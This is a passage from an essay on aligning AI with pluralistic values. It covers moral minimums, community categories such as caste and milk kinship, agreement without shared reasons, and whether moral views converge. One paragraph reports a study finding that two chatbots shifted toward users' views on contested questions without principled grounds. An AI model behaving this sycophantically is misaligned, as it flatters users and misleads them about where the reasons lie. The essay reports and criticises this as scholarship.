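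Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that AI systems should aim at competence while meeting a fixed minimum of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would let a system adapt to local conventions, such as date formats, and to real trade-offs, such as that between individualism and collectivism, but not to values that violate the minimum, even popular ones. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults consider physical punishment necessary. They see no neutral option here, because a system that followed local opinion everywhere would have to endorse hitting children in some places, and a system that refused would be overriding local opinion.

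They consider the objection that their floor is itself a product of the Western Enlightenment. They grant that any defence of it belongs to some tradition, but reply that each part of the floor has a standard other than people's preferences. Accuracy depends on the facts, and the competence of advice on its outcomes. Honesty depends on whether a system's statements match its own estimates, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably and impersonally.

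This reply works less well for categories than for facts. The doctor and the jurist who disagree about milk siblings can both be accurate, honest, lawful and competent. By Kazeev and Phan's test, their dispute is a legitimate trade-off, so the floor does not rule out this kind of pluralism.

A bigger problem is that the floor may not exclude what Kazeev and Phan most want it to exclude. They say a commitment against endorsing caste segregation should be non-negotiable. But if a landlord asked for help assigning flats by caste somewhere that permits it, a system could give accurate, honest and effective advice. Lawfulness would not clearly forbid this, because officials can apply a rule separating castes in a quite predictable way. Accuracy is a stronger constraint in the case of hitting children, since a system would have to tell parents about the evidence of harm. The principle that people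 have equal standing rules out the landlord's plan, but it has no external benchmark of the kind Kazeev and Phan rely on.

Mushkani includes equal standing directly in the minimum. A pluralistic system may exclude ontologies that deny equal standing to others, remove legally protected rights or enable targeted harm. For example, a model of public space should not use a concept of safety that treats the presence of marginalised people as a risk. Whoever excludes a category should identify it, give the reason, record who decided, preserve dissent where that is safe, and provide a way to appeal. Kazeev and Phan also want their minimum to be public and open to challenge, so they disagree with Mushkani more about what it contains than about whether people may dispute it.

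An appeal panel will have categories of its own, and if it could suspend the minimum requirement of equal standing whenever someone objected, the requirement would protect nobody. Equal standing can stay in force while people argue about it, and most useful appeals would probably be about how to apply it. For example, people who all accept equal standing may still need a hearing about a women-only swimming session, which some see as segregation and others see as the only way that some women can swim.

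### Who speaks for a community

The person who tells a milk bank or an AI company what a community's categories are is often powerful within that community. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that a group's more powerful members, usually men, tend to define its beliefs and interests. Respecting the group's customs can then give those members more power over women, whose lives depend heavily on customs about marriage, divorce and inheritance. Okin's example was France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in several wives. When journalists eventually interviewed the wives, the women said they had barely tolerated polygamy in their countries of origin and found it unbearable in France.

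The philosopher Uma Narayan questioned whether a community has a ready-made set of customs to report. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), she argued that people with power label some changes as a loss of tradition but not others. In Sierra Leone, families had largely given up the long initiation rites that used to precede female circumcision, because they lacked the time and money. Many still defended the cutting itself as essential to preserving tradition. Narayan also objected to dismissing feminists in countries like India as Westernised. Outsiders make this dismissal easier when they assume that authentic members of a community accept its official categories.

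In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams rejected the idea that cultures are self-contained wholes, each with a single moral outlook. Like Graeber, she thought that anyone who describes such an outlook has already chosen whose statements represent it. She also argued that people sometimes avoid finding out whether a practice is wrong, even when they could easily do so. So even if a practice is customary, some of the people living with it may have been able to question it.

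These are good reasons not to treat a community as a single voter, but they don't justify going back to one list, because a list written by a company's engineers also reflects the views of a small and powerful group. Fricker's argument applies within communities too. If a Hindu widow thinks the ban on eating fish wrongs her, her neighbours may have no category for her complaint.

A developer could record who proposed each category and who disputes it, and talk to a community's women and younger members without their elders present. It could also decline to apply the community's category to a member who rejects it. That would protect the widow's choice of dinner, but it doesn't help when members must decide something together. If some Havasupai wanted research on their ancestors' migration and others didn't, the laboratory could not satisfy both. The losing side would need a vote within the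 tribe and a way to reopen the question, and an outside developer can't provide either.

### Agreeing on what to do

The boy and girl will either marry or not, however many categories a hospital records. A critic might say that using several categories to describe a case only delays the choice of one over the others.

Often, though, people can agree on a decision without agreeing on how to describe it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed such cases in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). For example, people may all want to protect an endangered species, some because they think humans owe something to nature, some because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and others because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that judges should often decide cases this way. Doing so is easier, and it avoids ruling that the losing side's deepest convictions are false. An agreement to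 keep a register at a milk bank is another example.

The best-known example of agreement without shared reasons is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. In his introduction to a UNESCO collection on human rights, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain thought people could reach the same practical conclusions from incompatible beliefs.

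Brazil's delegation wanted the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to say that human beings were created in the image of God. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, argued against putting such a claim into a text meant for everyone, and Brazil withdrew the proposal. Delegates also removed the words "by nature" from the draft. The article now states that human beings are endowed with reason and conscience, without mentioning who or what endowed them.

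This solution fails when people disagree about who holds the right. Two governments can agree that everyone has a right to life, one for religious reasons and the other for secular ones. If only one of them thinks that "everyone" includes a fetus, keeping quiet about their reasons won't help, because they disagree about the conclusion. The drafters considered including protection of life from conception but left it out, so the Declaration did not settle the matter. For the same reason, an agreement that every person's property deserves respect would not have settled whether a river in New Zealand could own its bed.

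The Universal Declaration also left out an article on minorities, and its rights belong mainly to individuals. It contains no clear right of a people, such as the Havasupai, to control research on its members' blood. In 2007 the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognised that peoples hold rights, including over their cultural heritage and genetic resources. This time governments had to argue directly about who holds the rights. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the 2007 declaration, though all four later changed their position.

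When no such agreement is available, somebody has to choose. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts this for AI, arguing that when values are fundamentally opposed, design becomes a normative choice rather than an optimisation problem. Mushkani recommends "provisional consensus", meaning decisions with public reasons, a record of dissent and a way to revise them. This gives the losing side something to use the next time the question comes up, but it doesn't reduce their loss now. For example, a recorded objection will be little comfort to a jurist who thinks that a brother and sister have married.

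A chatbot and a user can also agree in words alone. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) note that both can say "fairness" or "harm" and mean different things. They want chatbots to point out such conflicts and to change position only for a reason, not because the user insists. In small tests on contested questions, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to move towards the user's view and did poorly at giving principled grounds for revising their own. An incompletely theorised agreement is safe only if both sides know what they have agreed to do, which a chatbot does not establish by repeating the user's word.

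### Recognising a category without endorsing it

Recognising a category is different from endorsing the judgments that people make with it. A hospital can treat two people as siblings for one purpose and as unrelated for another without accepting that the truth depends on whom you ask. A historian of the Inquisition can say who counted as a heretic, and correct a colleague who gets a case wrong, without thinking that heretics deserved punishment. A social worker may need to know what counts as witchcraft in a village to protect an old woman whose neighbours suspect her. The social worker can learn this and still believe that there are no witches, whereas a relativist would have to say that the woman really is a witch in the village but not in the capital.

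The separation is harder to keep up in official records. Registrars used to record some children as "illegitimate", and even those who disapproved of the stigma helped to spread it by writing the word. Developers can reduce this problem by attributing each label to the community that uses it and deciding separately what follows from the label. Attribution won't be enough for some categories. A label that marked certain families as polluting could hurt them no matter which community it was attributed to, which is another reason to have a common minimum.

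The argument from Wood's case is hard to reconcile with relativism. It depends on the claim that the professor had wronged her before anyone named the wrong, and that the missing category kept her and others from seeing how. If acts were wrong only according to the categories people had at the time, he would have done her no wrong of this kind until then. Fricker makes a similar point about theories that reduce knowledge to power. If being a knower only meant having the power to count as one, nobody could suffer an injustice by being dismissed as ignorant.

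### Whether moralities must converge

Rejecting relativism doesn't settle whether people would ever agree. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would arrive at a single set of beliefs and values. They treat it as optional, as geometers treat Euclid's parallel postulate. In their view, courts, conventions and compromise hold societies together even when their members differ. They would let communities customise the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and divide authority among users, developers and regulators.

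Christians hold that each human being has a soul and Buddhists deny it, yet the two can live in the same city. Leibo and colleagues give this as an example of a disagreement over categories, and argue that such disagreements have persisted despite education, information and time to think. Their longer paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), adds that a morality able to please everyone would have to be very thin, if it exists at all.

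A defender of convergence can reply that centuries of disagreement prove little, because nobody has ever had the ideal conditions. People also disagreed about the planets for a long time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that a narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but engineers found them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on them. Both replies depend on conditions that may well not hold. Engineers can see whether an aeroplane flies, but people who disagree about morality often also disagree about what would count as getting it right.

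One reader objected that Leibo and colleagues had misdescribed their target, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Under that proposal, AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but only where those wishes coincide. The reply was that people can't easily tell, from inside a culture, which of their rules others share. In practice, AI would act where the people measuring values think they coincide. The earlier evidence supports this worry by showing that people can all oppose "harm" and still apply the word to different acts.

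Another reader objected that some practices are atrocities, whatever a community thinks of them. Leibo and colleagues accept widely held prohibitions on acts such as war crimes, but defend them as practical principles that protect coexistence, not as timeless truths. This defence gives them only weak grounds for condemning oppression that keeps the peace. Slave societies have lasted for centuries, and it would be odd to count their stability in their favour. To condemn them, Leibo and colleagues would need a principle like equal standing, which people can defend without predicting that everyone will eventually accept it.

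Category pluralism doesn't depend on predicting whether moral views will converge. Two communities could come to agree on every moral principle and still count different relatives as siblings, just as countries that agree about road safety drive on different sides. They might even share the principle that nobody should lead people into breaking the kinship rules they live by. But people who came to agree on equal standing would have to give up a category that makes one caste a source of pollution to another.
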